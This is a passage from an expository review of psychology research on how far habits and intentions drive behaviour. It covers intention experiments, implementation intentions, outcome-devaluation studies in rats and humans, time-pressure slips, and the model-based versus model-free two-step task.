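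Imperfect measurement alone could make past behaviour look like a stronger predictor than intention. Suppose, as an invented example, that habit has no influence and that people's true intentions have a correlation of 0.8 with both past and later behaviour. Suppose also that questionnaire scores have a correlation of 0.75 with true intentions. Past and later behaviour will then have a correlation of 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8), and measured intention will have a correlation of 0.60 with each. With these numbers, the formula gives past behaviour a weight of 0.44 and intention a weight of 0.34, which is close to what Ouellette and Wood found for frequent acts.

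Wood and colleagues replied that measurement error cannot explain the whole pattern, because past behaviour predicts best when people have repeated an act in a stable context, whereas bad questionnaires should distort the results in every context. Different wording does not explain the contrast either, since about two thirds of the studies in each of Ouellette and Wood's groups had asked people what they intended, and the rest had asked what they expected to do. In *Habitual purchase and consumption*, Ji and Wood (2007) also rejected the assumption that every action needs a supporting intention. They quoted the psychologist Harry Triandis, who had argued in 1977 that intention alone governs a new behaviour and that habit tends to take over as the person repeats it.

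This reply is weak because it depends on a difference between frequent and rare acts, which Hagger and colleagues did not find. Better evidence comes from changing the setting. Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt (2005), in *Changing circumstances disrupting habits*, studied students moving to a new university. According to Wood and Neal's summary, the move disrupted everyday habits such as reading the newspaper when it changed particular features of the setting, and the students' goals did not explain the disruption. If past behaviour were only a stand-in for badly measured intentions, a new place to read the paper should not matter much. However, a new setting can also make an activity less convenient, and a person weighing up whether it was worth the effort would respond to that too.

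### Experiments that change intentions

Researchers can deal with part of this problem by running experiments that change people's intentions and checking whether their behaviour changes too. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to an intervention or a comparison group. On average, the interventions raised intention scores by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour scores by 0.36. If scores in both groups followed bell curves, the average person who received an intervention had a stronger intention than about 75% of the comparison group, but a higher behaviour score than only about 64%.

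Behaviour therefore changed a little over half as much as intention (0.36 ÷ 0.66 = 0.55). This ratio describes how much behaviour changes when somebody else has changed people's intentions, not how much of their behaviour is intended. It can be wrong in either direction. Webb and Sheeran included only experiments in which intentions had changed significantly, which probably makes the 0.66 too large and the ratio too small. But a programme that encourages people to exercise may also teach them how or remind them to go, which would change behaviour without working through intention and make the ratio too large.

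Webb and Sheeran concluded that intentions control behaviour much less than the correlational studies had suggested. In those studies intentions typically accounted for more than a quarter of the variation in behaviour, while a difference of 0.36 between two groups accounts for only about 3%. But the 3% is low partly because the interventions changed intentions only moderately. If the correlation of 0.54 that Ouellette and Wood found were entirely causal, raising intentions by 0.66 should raise behaviour by about 0.36 (0.54 × 0.66), which matches the observed difference. The match is partly luck, since the two reviews covered different behaviours, but it gives no reason to think the correlation is mostly non-causal.

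The same review found that changing intentions had less effect on behaviour where people could easily form habits. This supports Wood's side of the argument, but it is weaker evidence than the main result because the experimenters randomly assigned people to interventions, not to frequent or rare behaviours.

### Plans that hand an action to a cue

Many people who fail to act on an intention never decided when to act. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed a remedy called an implementation intention, in which a person chooses a cue and a response in advance. For example, "I want to lose weight" becomes "If I get home, I will eat an apple." Arriving home is then supposed to trigger the action without further thought.

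*The When and How of Planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2024), the largest review of the method, combined 642 tests. The average benefit ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 standard deviations, depending on the kind of outcome. It was larger when people put the plan in if-then form, were strongly motivated and rehearsed the plan. Gollwitzer and Sheeran's widely quoted 2006 estimate, from 94 tests, was 0.65, near the top of the newer range.

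Gollwitzer has described such plans as creating "instant habits", which would mean that a one-sentence plan could have the effect of long repetition. Van Timmeren, O'Doherty and colleagues tested this in *Can the Brain Strategically Go on Automatic Pilot?*, with 41 adults in a brain scanner. The participants played a hungry skateboarder who had to collect valuable ice creams and avoid worthless ones. Each of the eight vans always delivered one kind of ice cream, and the player had half a second to press a button or hold back. Participants rehearsed an if-then plan for half of the vans ("if I see this van, then I will press") and a goal that named only the ice cream for the others.

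The experimenters then changed which ice creams were valuable, so that some of the rehearsed responses were wrong. If the plans had created habits, people should have had particular trouble changing their responses to the vans in those plans. They did not, although the plans had made them faster and more accurate early in training. In an earlier version of the experiment, if-then plans made people perform worse after the change, but the drop was the same whether or not a van's correct response had changed. A habit should have helped with the vans whose correct response stayed the same, so habit does not explain that result either.

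Wood and Neal draw a similar distinction from an experiment in which students planned when and where to study. The students kept to these plans only if they actively held the goal of studying. An implementation intention therefore seems to start an action automatically, but the action still depends on what the person wants, so an action that starts without thought is not necessarily a habit. However, a two-hour game with 41 players cannot show whether a plan is still this flexible after someone has followed it for a year.

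### When people mean to break a habit

Most studies measure habits and intentions that favour the same behaviour, such as a habit of driving to work and an intention to drive there. This makes it hard to test whether strong habits override intentions, since few people in the sample have a strong habit and a contrary intention. In *Do habits always override intentions?*, Gardner, Corbridge and McGowan (2015) instead asked 239 adults how automatically they ate unhealthy snacks and how strongly they intended to avoid them. Two weeks later the participants reported how often they had eaten each of 21 snack foods, 14 of which the researchers classed as unhealthy.

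Both measures predicted snacking. People whose snacking habit was one standard deviation stronger ate 0.23 standard deviations more, and people whose intention to abstain was one standard deviation stronger ate 0.17 less. Intending to abstain seems to have helped people with strong habits about as much as anyone else. It should have helped them less if habits override intentions, but there was no clear sign of this (p = 0.21), and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

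This is evidence against the idea that a strong habit stops intention from influencing behaviour, but the study could easily have missed a small effect. It also counted each person's snacks as a total over two weeks, which can hide differences between occasions. A woman might intend to avoid biscuits, resist them every morning when she is alert, and eat them out of habit every evening when she is tired. Her total would show only that both intention and habit had mattered. Even with age, sex, weight and education included, the measures explained only about 12% of the variation in snacking, so other factors mostly determined how much people snacked.

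Diaries that follow one intention at a time show more clearly how often people do what they meant to do. Haas, Hering and colleagues (2026), in *Why do we forget?*, asked 102 distance-learning students to write down each evening two non-routine things they intended to do the next day, such as paying a bill or ringing a friend. The following evening, the students reported whether they had done them. They had not carried out 31% of the 1,823 intentions. In a second dataset, which Scott and Gilbert had collected from 112 adults, participants had not carried out 32% of 409 plans.

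Forgetting explained only about a tenth of the cases in which students failed to do what they intended. They had changed their priorities or rescheduled in 34% of cases, run out of time in 17%, and been too tired or unmotivated in 15%. An unfulfilled intention is therefore poor evidence that habit or impulse took over, since a person who drops a trip to the bank because her daughter is ill may still have planned well.

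Wieland, Ebner-Priemer and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Delay in Goal-Directed Action*, found a somewhat higher success rate. Each evening, their 75 German students named tasks for the next day and when they meant to start each one. At that time, they received a phone message showing the task and answered whether they would begin it right now. They said yes for 79% of 501 study tasks. The true rate without the phone was probably lower, because the message was also a reminder and a student who pressed "yes" may not have started.

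Wieland and colleagues also asked the students to rate each task twice, once when they planned it and once when it was due. When a task's importance to a student rose by one standard deviation overnight, the odds of putting it off fell by about 60%. When its unpleasantness rose by the same amount, the odds doubled. The students' scores on general procrastination questionnaires did not predict which of them would delay. Whether they started work depended on what they thought of the task at that moment, as one would expect of goal-directed action.

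These diaries start with people's intentions and follow them forward, so they cannot show what share of all behaviour is intended. Other diaries and text-message surveys of everyday life start with behaviour and ask what led to it. Haas and colleagues also deliberately left out routine activities, where habit is most likely to compete with intention.

### Phone masts, gyms and hospital sinks

Automatic records let researchers study behaviour without asking people about it. In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2010) used three months of mobile phone records from 50,000 people. Each call or text showed which phone mast the person was near, and the researchers asked how accurately a person's past locations could predict where they would be in the next hour.

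They measured uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If they knew only how many places a typical person visited, their uncertainty about where the person would go next was about 6 bits, equivalent to 64 equally likely places. It fell to about 0.8 bits, equivalent to fewer than two equally likely places, when they also knew how often and in what order the person visited them.

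A standard result in information theory, Fano's inequality, converts this uncertainty into the best possible accuracy. If *S* is the uncertainty, *N* the number of places and *p* the highest achievable share of correct predictions, then

*S* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*) log₂(*N* − 1).

With *S* at 0.8 and *N* at 64, *p* is about 0.93. Song and colleagues also reported 93% for the typical person, and hardly anyone fell below 80%. The 93% is an upper limit for an ideal prediction method, not an accuracy they achieved.

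Much of this predictability comes from people staying where they are. Someone asleep at home at three in the morning will probably still be there at four, and each such hour counts as a correct prediction. Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2017), in *An Alternative Approach to the Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, removed this effect by considering only where people went next when they moved. Using location data from 604 people, they estimated that at most 71% of these next locations could be predicted.

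Neither figure measures habit, because plans, work schedules and bus timetables can also make behaviour regular enough to predict. A nurse might compare her shifts with the bus times and her son's football practice every Sunday and work out the best timetable for the week. If her circumstances rarely change, her timetable will rarely change either. A colleague with the same shifts might follow the same route without thinking, and their phone records would be identical. Some habits may also be impossible to predict from time and location, such as those triggered by a mood rather than a place.

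To tell the nurses apart, a researcher would have to change something, such as the bus route, and see who adjusted. Buyalskaya and colleagues (2023) came closer to doing this in *What Can Machine Learning Teach Us about Habit Formation?*. They had more than 12 million observations of gym attendance and more than 40 million of handwashing by hospital staff, whose badges recorded when they used the sinks and dispensers. For each person, a computer program selected the circumstances that best predicted the behaviour, such as the day of the week or the time since the last visit. The researchers then tracked how predictable the person became and treated a habit as formed when predictability levelled off.

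Handwashing typically took weeks to level off and going to the gym took months, which contradicts the popular belief that every habit takes 21 days to form. The difference is not surprising, since hospital workers get far more chances to practise in a week than gym members do. Levelling off is only a sign of regularity, not necessarily of habit, because a new gym member may also spend several months finding out which evenings suit her.

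Buyalskaya and colleagues therefore also looked at an intervention to increase gym attendance. Members whose attendance was more predictable responded less, as habit theory predicts. This comparison resembles the stricter laboratory tests in which researchers make an outcome worthless and check whether the action stops. But a member who has worked out that Monday, Wednesday and Friday suit her best may have no reason to add a Saturday for a small reward. Her attendance would then be predictable and hard to change because she had planned it well.

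### Goals that people do not know they have

Research on intentions assumes that people can report their goals. Bargh and Chartrand (1999), in *The Unbearable Automaticity of Being*, argued that the environment sets off most of what people do through processes outside their awareness, and that these processes include the pursuit of goals. If a man has often tried to impress people at parties, walking into one may revive that goal without his noticing.

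An unconscious goal of this kind would differ from a habit. Wood and Neal point out that a habit produces the same response each time, while a goal can be pursued by different means. The man might pursue his goal, without being aware of it, by telling jokes at one party and talking about his job at another. If Bargh and Chartrand's claim is correct, it limits how much people consciously decide, but the rest need not be habit.

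Much of their evidence came from priming experiments, in which people encounter words or images related to an idea and then, supposedly, act on it without realising. The best known is by Bargh, Chen and Burrows (1996), who had students unscramble sentences containing words associated with old age. The students then walked down a corridor more slowly than others who had seen neutral words. Wood and Neal note that even if the effect were real, the words could have changed only how the students walked, because the students had already decided to walk down the corridor.

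Doyen and colleagues (2012) repeated the experiment with 120 people, timing them with infrared beams instead of a stopwatch, and found no slowing. In a second experiment they told some of the experimenters to expect slow walking, and the slowing appeared only with those experimenters. The experimenters' expectations may have influenced the walkers.

Attempts to repeat other priming studies have also failed. Harris and colleagues (2013) twice failed to reproduce a finding that words about achievement improved people's performance on a later task. That task tests unconscious goals more directly than slow walking does. O'Donnell and colleagues (2018) combined results from 23 laboratories and 4,493 people to test whether people answer general-knowledge questions better after thinking about a professor than after thinking about football hooligans. The difference was 0.14 percentage points, which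 is indistinguishable from zero.

These failures do not rule out every kind of priming. Weingarten and colleagues (2016) combined 133 studies and found an average effect of about 0.35 standard deviations, with a larger effect when people valued the primed goal. But researchers are more likely to publish striking successes than failures, and statistical corrections for this are imperfect. The large replications deserve more weight because their organisers committed in advance to publishing whatever they found. Priming may sometimes influence behaviour slightly, but this evidence does not show that it drives most of everyday life.

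Bargh and Chartrand also argued that conscious self-control is too limited to govern much behaviour. They cited research by the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues suggesting that even small acts of self-control use up a limited mental resource. This effect, known as ego depletion, has not replicated well either. When 23 laboratories tested it with more than 2,000 people in 2016, the average effect was close to zero. Bargh and Chartrand also noted that Baumeister's group thought the conscious self played a causal role only about 5% of the time, but this figure was not a measurement.

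Baumeister later argued for the importance of conscious thought. *Do Conscious Thoughts Cause Behavior?* (Baumeister, Masicampo and Vohs, 2011) reviewed experiments that randomly assigned people to think about something and then recorded what they did. Random assignment rules out the possibility that an earlier unconscious process produced both the thought and the action. In one such experiment (Pham and Taylor, 1999), students who imagined studying for an exam did better than students who imagined getting a good mark. Implementation intentions are another example, since experimenters ask people to form them consciously.

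Baumeister and colleagues concluded that conscious thoughts do cause behaviour, though often indirectly and after a delay. They thought conscious thought was especially useful for considering things that are not present, such as next week's exam, and for choosing between options. They accepted that unconscious processes also contribute, and suggested that almost every action may come from a mixture of the two. The experiments they reviewed show that people act differently when prompted to think ahead, but random assignment cannot measure how often people do so unprompted.

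## Experiments that take away the reason for an action

Someone who acts to get a result should stop when the result is no longer worth having, whereas a habit should continue, at least for a while. Researchers can seldom test this in everyday life, but in a laboratory they can make the result worthless and see whether the action stops. They developed this method, called *outcome devaluation*, with rats.

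### Rats and unwanted food

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes a test that the psychologists Adams and Dickinson devised to find out whether a rat that seems to be working for food really is. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then takes the rat out of the chamber and makes the pellets less appealing to it, either by letting it eat many of them or by making it feel sick after eating some. Finally, the rat goes back to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

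The lever delivers no pellets during the test because a few unpleasant ones would teach the rat that pressing now leads to something nasty, and it would then stop even if it had been pressing by habit. Without pellets, the rat has reason to press less only if it knows that the lever used to bring them and takes into account that it no longer wants them. A rat that presses less straight away is therefore goal-directed in the sense used here.

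After moderate training, rats press a lever less for food they no longer want than for food they still want, but after much longer training they press about as often for both. Psychologists took this to mean that repetition turns a goal-directed action into a habit prompted by the sight of the lever or the chamber.

Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues point out in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that persistence is weaker evidence of a habit than stopping is of a goal. A rat may keep pressing because it is confused, because it never learned what the lever did, or because it is trying things out now that the food has stopped. The evidence for habit also depends on finding no difference between two rates of pressing, and a small group of animals can easily fail to show a difference that exists. The length of the test matters too, because rats gradually stop pressing a lever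 that delivers nothing, and a difference that is clear at the start may not show in the total for the whole session.

Rats also form habits only under particular conditions. They do so most reliably when they have one lever and one food, and tend to stay goal-directed if they have learned two actions that bring different foods. Habits form more readily when food becomes available after a certain time rather than after a certain number of presses, so that pressing faster earns little extra. Adams's well-known 1982 result came from rats that earned food by the number of presses, and later researchers have had difficulty repeating it. Watson and colleagues call the need for such specific conditions vexing, since people seem to form habits easily in everyday life, where they have many more options than a rat with one lever.

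### Three days of pressing for snacks

For years, only one experiment had shown this effect of practice in people. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues had 31 people press keys for two kinds of snack while lying in a brain scanner. According to de Wit and colleagues, an image on the screen showed which snack was available, and a reward came up about every ten seconds. Sixteen people trained on one day and fifteen on three consecutive days. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they no longer enjoyed it, and saw the images again with no snacks on offer. The people who had trained for one day pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing for it.

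Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits in this way. The last two attempts closely followed the procedure of Tricomi and colleagues, but without the scanner.

| People | What they did | Practice compared | How the researchers removed the reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Pressed a foot pedal to avoid a shock to one wrist | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Disconnected the electrodes on one wrist | Responses fell by 74% for that wrist and 2% for the other, with no reliable effect of practice |
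| 72 | Pressed a foot pedal to avoid a loud noise in one ear | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Removed one earpiece | Responses fell by 79% for that ear and not at all for the other, with no consistent effect of practice |
| 43 | Pressed a key to win pictures of coins | 32 and 160 trials per signal, in the same people | Announced a "stock market crash" after which some coins cost points | People pressed mainly for coins that had kept their value, however long they had practised |
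| 64 | Pressed a key for chocolates or corn chips | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | Let people eat one snack until they wanted no more | Both groups favoured the snack they still wanted |
| 51 | Pressed a key for chocolates or popcorn | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | Let people eat one snack until they wanted no more | Both groups favoured the snack they still wanted |

De Wit and colleagues calculated from the size of Tricomi and colleagues' effect that 16 people would give them an 80% chance of detecting it, and their samples were not small compared with the original study's. Their five failures differ in how strongly they suggest that practice made no difference. In the last three experiments, the data were about four times as probable if practice made no difference as if it did. In the shock experiment the ratio was less than two, and in the noise experiment the data slightly favoured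 some effect of practice. Even that effect did not look like a growing habit, because the people with the most practice were, if anything, more flexible than those with a medium amount.

A difference in the instructions, rather than habit, could explain the original result. In their two repeats, de Wit and colleagues told people every day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more of a snack. Tricomi and colleagues had said this only on the first day, so their one-day group heard it on the day of the test and their three-day group heard it two days earlier. The Dutch and American teams suspected that the difference was minor, but nobody had tested its effect.

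People in the popcorn experiment also rated their pressing on the Self-Report Behavioural Automaticity Index. After three days' practice, they agreed more strongly that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to", although their overall scores were not reliably higher. They were still just as ready to cut down on the unwanted snack. If an action can come to feel more automatic without becoming less flexible, surveys that identify habits by how automatic an action feels will include some actions that people would drop at once if the reason disappeared.

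Three days may be too short to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days (range 18 to 254) to form one. The thousands of key presses in the snack experiments do not fully make up for the short training period, because people made them in a few sessions.

Pool, Gera and colleagues, including Tricomi, later ran a larger test of the snack task, reported in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression*, with 306 people in Pasadena, Hamburg, Sydney and Tel Aviv. They registered their main analysis in advance. Longer training did not reliably make people less sensitive to having had enough of a snack in any of the five samples, two of which came from Pasadena.

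On average, people in every sample pressed less for the snack they no longer wanted, which would normally count as goal-directed behaviour. But Pool and colleagues estimated that 212 of the 306 people had changed their pressing little or not at all, and that the other 94 accounted for the average effect. The unresponsive group made up 68% of those with short training and 71% of those with long training.

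Pool and colleagues favour the explanation that the task creates habits so quickly that most people had one after the first day, and further practice could add little. But people may also have kept pressing for other reasons. They lost nothing by pressing, and a participant who was full of chocolate might still have thought the experimenter wanted them to press.

Pool and colleagues then looked for differences between people that might explain the mixed results. Among the 199 participants who had completed questionnaires on stress, anxiety and impulsiveness, longer training appeared to make pressing more habitual in those who reported little worry, anxiety and isolation. It made no reliable difference in those who reported a lot, whose pressing already seemed habitual after the short training. The researchers had not planned this analysis, which covered only some of the participants, and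 they measured people's stress rather than varying it.

If the finding is right, it might explain why the original experiment succeeded. Pool and colleagues cite evidence that people who volunteer for brain-scanning studies are less anxious than other volunteers, so Tricomi and colleagues may have tested unusually calm people. De Wit and colleagues had earlier suggested almost the opposite, that a noisy scanner is stressful and stress speeds up habits. Since both low and high stress have been used to explain the same result, neither explanation is convincing until somebody varies stress and training in the same experiment.

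### Responding before there is time to think

In 2019, Hardwick and colleagues suggested instead that people in such experiments do form habits, but replace the habitual response with a better one before anybody can see it. To reveal the habit, a researcher would have to make people respond sooner than they would choose to.

Twenty-two people learned which of four keys went with each of four unfamiliar symbols, then practised for 4,000 trials over four days. The researchers then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols and let people learn the new arrangement at their own pace. This took about 44 trials, compared with 40 when they had hardly practised the old arrangement, so by that measure four days of practice had produced no habit.

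The researchers then controlled how long people had to prepare. Participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth, and the symbol appeared up to 1.2 seconds before that tone. With less than 300 milliseconds to prepare, they could only guess. With 300 to 600 milliseconds, they often pressed the key that had been correct during practice. With more time, they mostly stopped making these errors. Watson and colleagues stress that the slips appeared after the four days of practice but not after minimal practice, so this time training made a difference.

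Hardwick and colleagues explained the pattern with a model in which two responses become ready at different moments. Seeing the symbol prepares the practised response quickly and the correct new response more slowly, and the new one replaces the old one as soon as it is ready. Preparing a response does not set it off. When the fourth tone sounds, the person makes whichever response is ready at that moment. If *H*(*t*) is the probability that the habitual response is ready by time *t*, and *N*(*t*) the probability that the new one is, and if the two times are independent, then the probability of a habitual error, leaving aside guesses, is

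*E*(*t*) = *H*(*t*) × (1 − *N*(*t*)).

The same habit can produce different error rates depending on how long a person has to respond. Suppose, as an invented example, that the habitual response takes 400 milliseconds on average to prepare and the new one 550, each with a standard deviation of 100. Someone who has to press after 250 milliseconds will make the habitual error about 7% of the time, because even the habitual response is seldom ready. The figure rises to 58% after 450 milliseconds and falls to 2% after 750, because by then the new response has nearly always replaced the old one.

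In a second experiment, 14 people who practised for 20 days and 20,000 trials made more habitual errors under time pressure than people who had practised for four days. Hardwick and colleagues' model can explain this without assuming that the habit had become harder to override. Extra practice had made the old response ready sooner, which left a longer interval in which people could give it by mistake.

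The timing may also explain some of the earlier failures. In the coin task, de Wit and colleagues showed each image for one second. They also gave the popcorn group a speeded test, with each image on screen for 0.8 seconds, and people pressed for the unwanted snack on average fewer than 3 times out of 27. If people prepare responses in these tasks about as fast as in Hardwick and colleagues' experiment, either limit leaves enough time to replace a habitual response with a better one. The comparison is imperfect because Hardwick and colleagues changed which key was correct, not whether its result was worth having, and because their participants had to press a different key rather than none.

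Taking up people's attention has a similar effect to hurrying them. Van Timmeren, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *Taxing working memory shifts the balance from goals to stimulus-response habits*, gave half of their participants an extra memory task during a devaluation test. As the researchers had predicted, those participants more often made practised responses whose results had lost their value. Time pressure had this effect again in a week-long online experiment with 60 people, which Sosliuk, Bodnar and colleagues (2026) presented as a conference poster, *Accelerating Habits*.

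A habit can also slow people down rather than cause an error. Watson and colleagues describe a task by Luque and colleagues (2020) in which people pressed keys to collect diamonds, some of which then lost their value. After three days' training, but not after one, people were slower when they had to press a different key from usual. In another experiment, by Ceceli and colleagues (2020), people found it harder to hold back when the signal to stop was green than when it was red, purple or blue. Participants had presumably acquired this habit from years of traffic lights, so the experimenters did not need to train it.

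A less artificial way to detect habits is to let people correct themselves. *Computational insights from a novel habit induction protocol*, by Oh and Collins, describes a task in which students pressed keys to move a coloured figure through a maze. One set of keys was correct when the figure was orange, and two of those keys changed places when it was blue. One group practised the orange set for 200 trials and another for 600 before learning the blue one. In the test, orange and blue trials came in random order, and people could keep pressing keys for three seconds. The figure turned black after the first step, so they had to remember which set applied. Early in those three seconds, the group with more practice showed a stronger bias towards the orange set, but by the end the two groups were much alike.

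One would expect this pattern if habitual responses come first and goals then correct them, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Oh and Collins analysed only 73 of the 160 students who finished, mostly because the others were inattentive, failed to learn the second set or pressed keys indiscriminately. The difference between the groups also came largely from the orange trials, where extra practice led to fewer slips. On the blue trials, where a habit should have caused more slips, the difference was not statistically reliable. Extra practice certainly improved performance on the old task, but the evidence that it harmed performance on the new one is weaker.

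Training does seem to have the same effect in people as in rats under some conditions. Researchers have found the effect with a smartphone app that participants could open at any time of day to win rewards, which spread practice through their ordinary lives. The failure of shorter laboratory training to produce the effect therefore does not show that practice has no influence on human habits.

### Slips outside the laboratory

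Most people can find evidence for habit in their own lives. A man sets out on Saturday to visit a friend, stops paying attention, and finds himself on the road to work. Psychologists call this an *action slip*, which means doing the usual thing when you meant to do something else. Watson and colleagues use nearly the same example to argue for a separate habit system, since the man's goal of visiting his friend cannot explain why he is heading to work.

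In the 1970s, the British psychologist James Reason asked volunteers to keep diaries of their slips. Such diaries can show what kinds of slip people make, but the number of slips can't show how much behaviour is habitual, because a habit causes a slip only when the person meant to do something else. Suppose a man drives to work out of habit five days a week and to his friend's house on Saturdays, and on one Saturday in ten he turns towards work by mistake. In ten weeks, he makes 50 habitual journeys and one slip. The diaries also leave out any slips that people don't notice.

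Linnebank, Kindt and de Wit (2018), in *Investigating the balance between goal-directed and habitual control*, provoked slips at people's own front doors. They gave participants two key covers in different colours, one for the house key and one for a dummy key of similar shape. After three or six weeks, participants swapped the covers, so someone who had learned to reach for the red key now needed the blue one. For four days at the start of the learning period, four at the end and four after the swap, participants filled in a short form whenever they came home, recording whether they had reached for the wrong key, how much effort and time the choice had taken, and whether they had been thinking about the keys.

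The 38 people in the analysis were paying less attention to the keys by the end of the learning period than at the beginning. After the swap, they made more mistakes and found the choice slower and harder than in the days just before it. The effect was no larger after six weeks of use than after three. The result fits a habit that people had to overcome, but unfamiliarity probably also played a part. Mistakes after the swap were not significantly more common than in the first days of the study, when the colours were new to everyone, though the choice took more effort than it had then.

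Linnebank and colleagues also gave participants a laboratory test of action slips. People responded on 81% of the occasions when they should have and on 31% of those when they should have held back. Their scores had almost no relation to the mistakes, time and effort they reported after the swap, though those who did badly on the test did have to pay more attention to their keys. If some people are more prone to habit than others, those who did badly should have struggled most with their keys. A sample of 38 could miss a modest relationship, but the study does not support using someone's slips in a laboratory to measure how often they slip at home.

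Neal and colleagues (2011) tested devaluation in an everyday setting by giving people stale popcorn. According to de Wit and colleagues' summary, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more than others did there, but not in a meeting room. If they had been eating for the taste, the staleness should have put them off in both places.

The psychologist Jan De Houwer has questioned this conclusion. According to Watson and colleagues, he suggests that regular cinema-goers may feel that popcorn, fresh or stale, completes the experience of seeing a film. They would then still have a reason to eat stale popcorn, because making it stale removed only one of the things they wanted from it. The same objection applies to other experiments of this kind, since an experimenter can never be sure of having removed every reason a person might have for an action.

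### Flexible people or hidden habits

Some psychologists hold that all choices are goal-directed, and that what looks like habit serves an aim the researcher has overlooked. Their best evidence is how readily people drop an action that no longer benefits them, even after thousands of repetitions. De Wit and colleagues make a narrower claim. They think existing devaluation tests mostly measure how well goal-directed control works, so poor scores in people with compulsive disorders may reflect weak control more than strong habits.

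The alternative is that habits are present but people usually override them. This better explains the effects of time pressure and distraction. People in Hardwick and colleagues' experiment had learned the new keys and pressed them correctly when they had enough time, so they had no reason to press the old ones when rushed. Someone who favours a goal-based explanation could reply that participants briefly remembered the old rule and acted on it, so the error was goal-directed but misinformed. But they would still have to explain why practice makes the old rule come to mind first, and their explanation would closely resemble a learned link between a symbol and a key.

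Hidden habits can account for almost any result, because a slip can be explained as a habit that escaped control and the absence of a slip as a habit that was suppressed. Leeho and colleagues therefore looked for evidence of the stage in between, when a cue has prepared an action but the person has not yet carried it out or held it back. They examined behavioural tasks, questionnaires, reaction times and measures of brain activity, and found that most of these capture the eventual behaviour rather than the preparation. A study that finds no sign of an impulse may therefore have been unable to detect one. The case for hidden habits is good where a practised response appears under pressure, but much weaker where it never appears.

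Laboratory tests may also make people look more flexible than they are at home, because the experimenter usually makes the change obvious. Participants see an electrode come off, or a cross appear over a coin, and know that a new phase has begun. Someone who has decided to give up sugar gets no such signal when he walks into his kitchen, and has to remember the decision himself, possibly while talking to somebody. Watson, Gladwin and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, designed a test in which half of the outcomes are valuable and half are not, so that people already have practice in holding back before any values change.

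Neither interpretation gives a percentage for daily life. The 212 unresponsive people in the four-laboratory study were 69% of the sample. That figure is a share of people in one key-pressing task, so it isn't comparable to the 65% of everyday behaviours that Rebar and colleagues attributed to habit. Error rates in timed tasks don't give a percentage for daily life either, because a researcher can raise or lower them by changing the time limit.

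These experiments also reveal a habit only when it conflicts with what would now be best, so they cannot show how habitual routines are when they still serve people's goals. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often have no way to devalue the results of routines such as brushing one's teeth before bed.

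## Experiments that separate planning from repeating what was rewarded

Devaluation tests change the value of an action's result only once. In many everyday situations, these values keep changing and people keep learning from experience. Suppose roadworks divert a man's usual bus, and it drops him beside an excellent bakery that a different bus normally passes. If rewards simply strengthen whatever action came before them, he will be more inclined to take his usual bus tomorrow, but if he works out which bus normally goes to the bakery, he will take the other one.

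Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from rewards, call these two ways of choosing *model-free* and *model-based control*. In model-free control, a person chooses by the value each action has gained from past rewards, without predicting where the action will lead. In model-based control, the person chooses using a learned model of what each action leads to. A man who compares where the two buses go before getting on is using model-based control and is planning in the sense used here.

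### The two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a game around accidents like the diverted bus. Seventeen people each played 201 rounds in a brain scanner. Each round began with a choice between two Tibetan characters (A and B here). A led to, say, a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, while B did the reverse. Each screen offered two more characters, and the player picked one and either won money or got nothing. Players had two seconds for each choice.

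The chance of winning with each of the four second-stage characters drifted independently between 25% and 75%, so players had to keep finding out which was best. The experimenters told them beforehand that each first-stage character led mainly to one screen and that this would not change, but did not say which character led where.

A model-free learner keeps a value for each first-stage character and moves it towards the latest result. If *r* is 1 for a win and 0 for nothing, then after choosing A

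*MF*(A) ← *MF*(A) + *α* × (*r* − *MF*(A)).

The learning rate *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how far the value moves. The difference in brackets is called the *prediction error*. The formula leaves out the screen that came between the choice and the money. Daw and colleagues fitted a more general version, in which reaching a promising screen can also strengthen the first choice. Neither version uses the 70% and 30% probabilities.

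A model-based learner applies the same kind of update only to the second-stage characters. It then works out what A is worth from where A leads:

*MB*(A) = 0.7 × (value of the best pink character) + 0.3 × (value of the best blue character).

For B, the 0.7 and 0.3 change places. Daw and colleagues assumed that a player's choices depend on a mixture of the two values,

*Q*(A) = *w* × *MB*(A) + (1 − *w*) × *MF*(A),

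where *w* is 1 for a purely model-based player and 0 for a purely model-free one. The further *Q*(A) is above *Q*(B), the more likely the player is to choose A.

Suppose every value starts at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.5. A player chooses A, reaches the blue screen by the less likely route, picks a blue character and wins. That character's value rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75. The model-free value of A also rises to 0.75 by the same calculation, while B stays at 0.5, so a model-free player now prefers A.

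A model-based player has learned that a blue character is good, and B is more likely than A to lead to one. A is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575, while B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675. This player will tend to switch to B, even though choosing A just won money.

| What happened last round | Model-free player | Model-based player |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Tends to repeat the first choice | Tends to repeat the first choice |
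| Usual screen, no win | Tends to switch | Tends to switch |
| Unusual screen, win | Tends to repeat the first choice | Tends to switch |
| Unusual screen, no win | Tends to switch | Tends to repeat the first choice |

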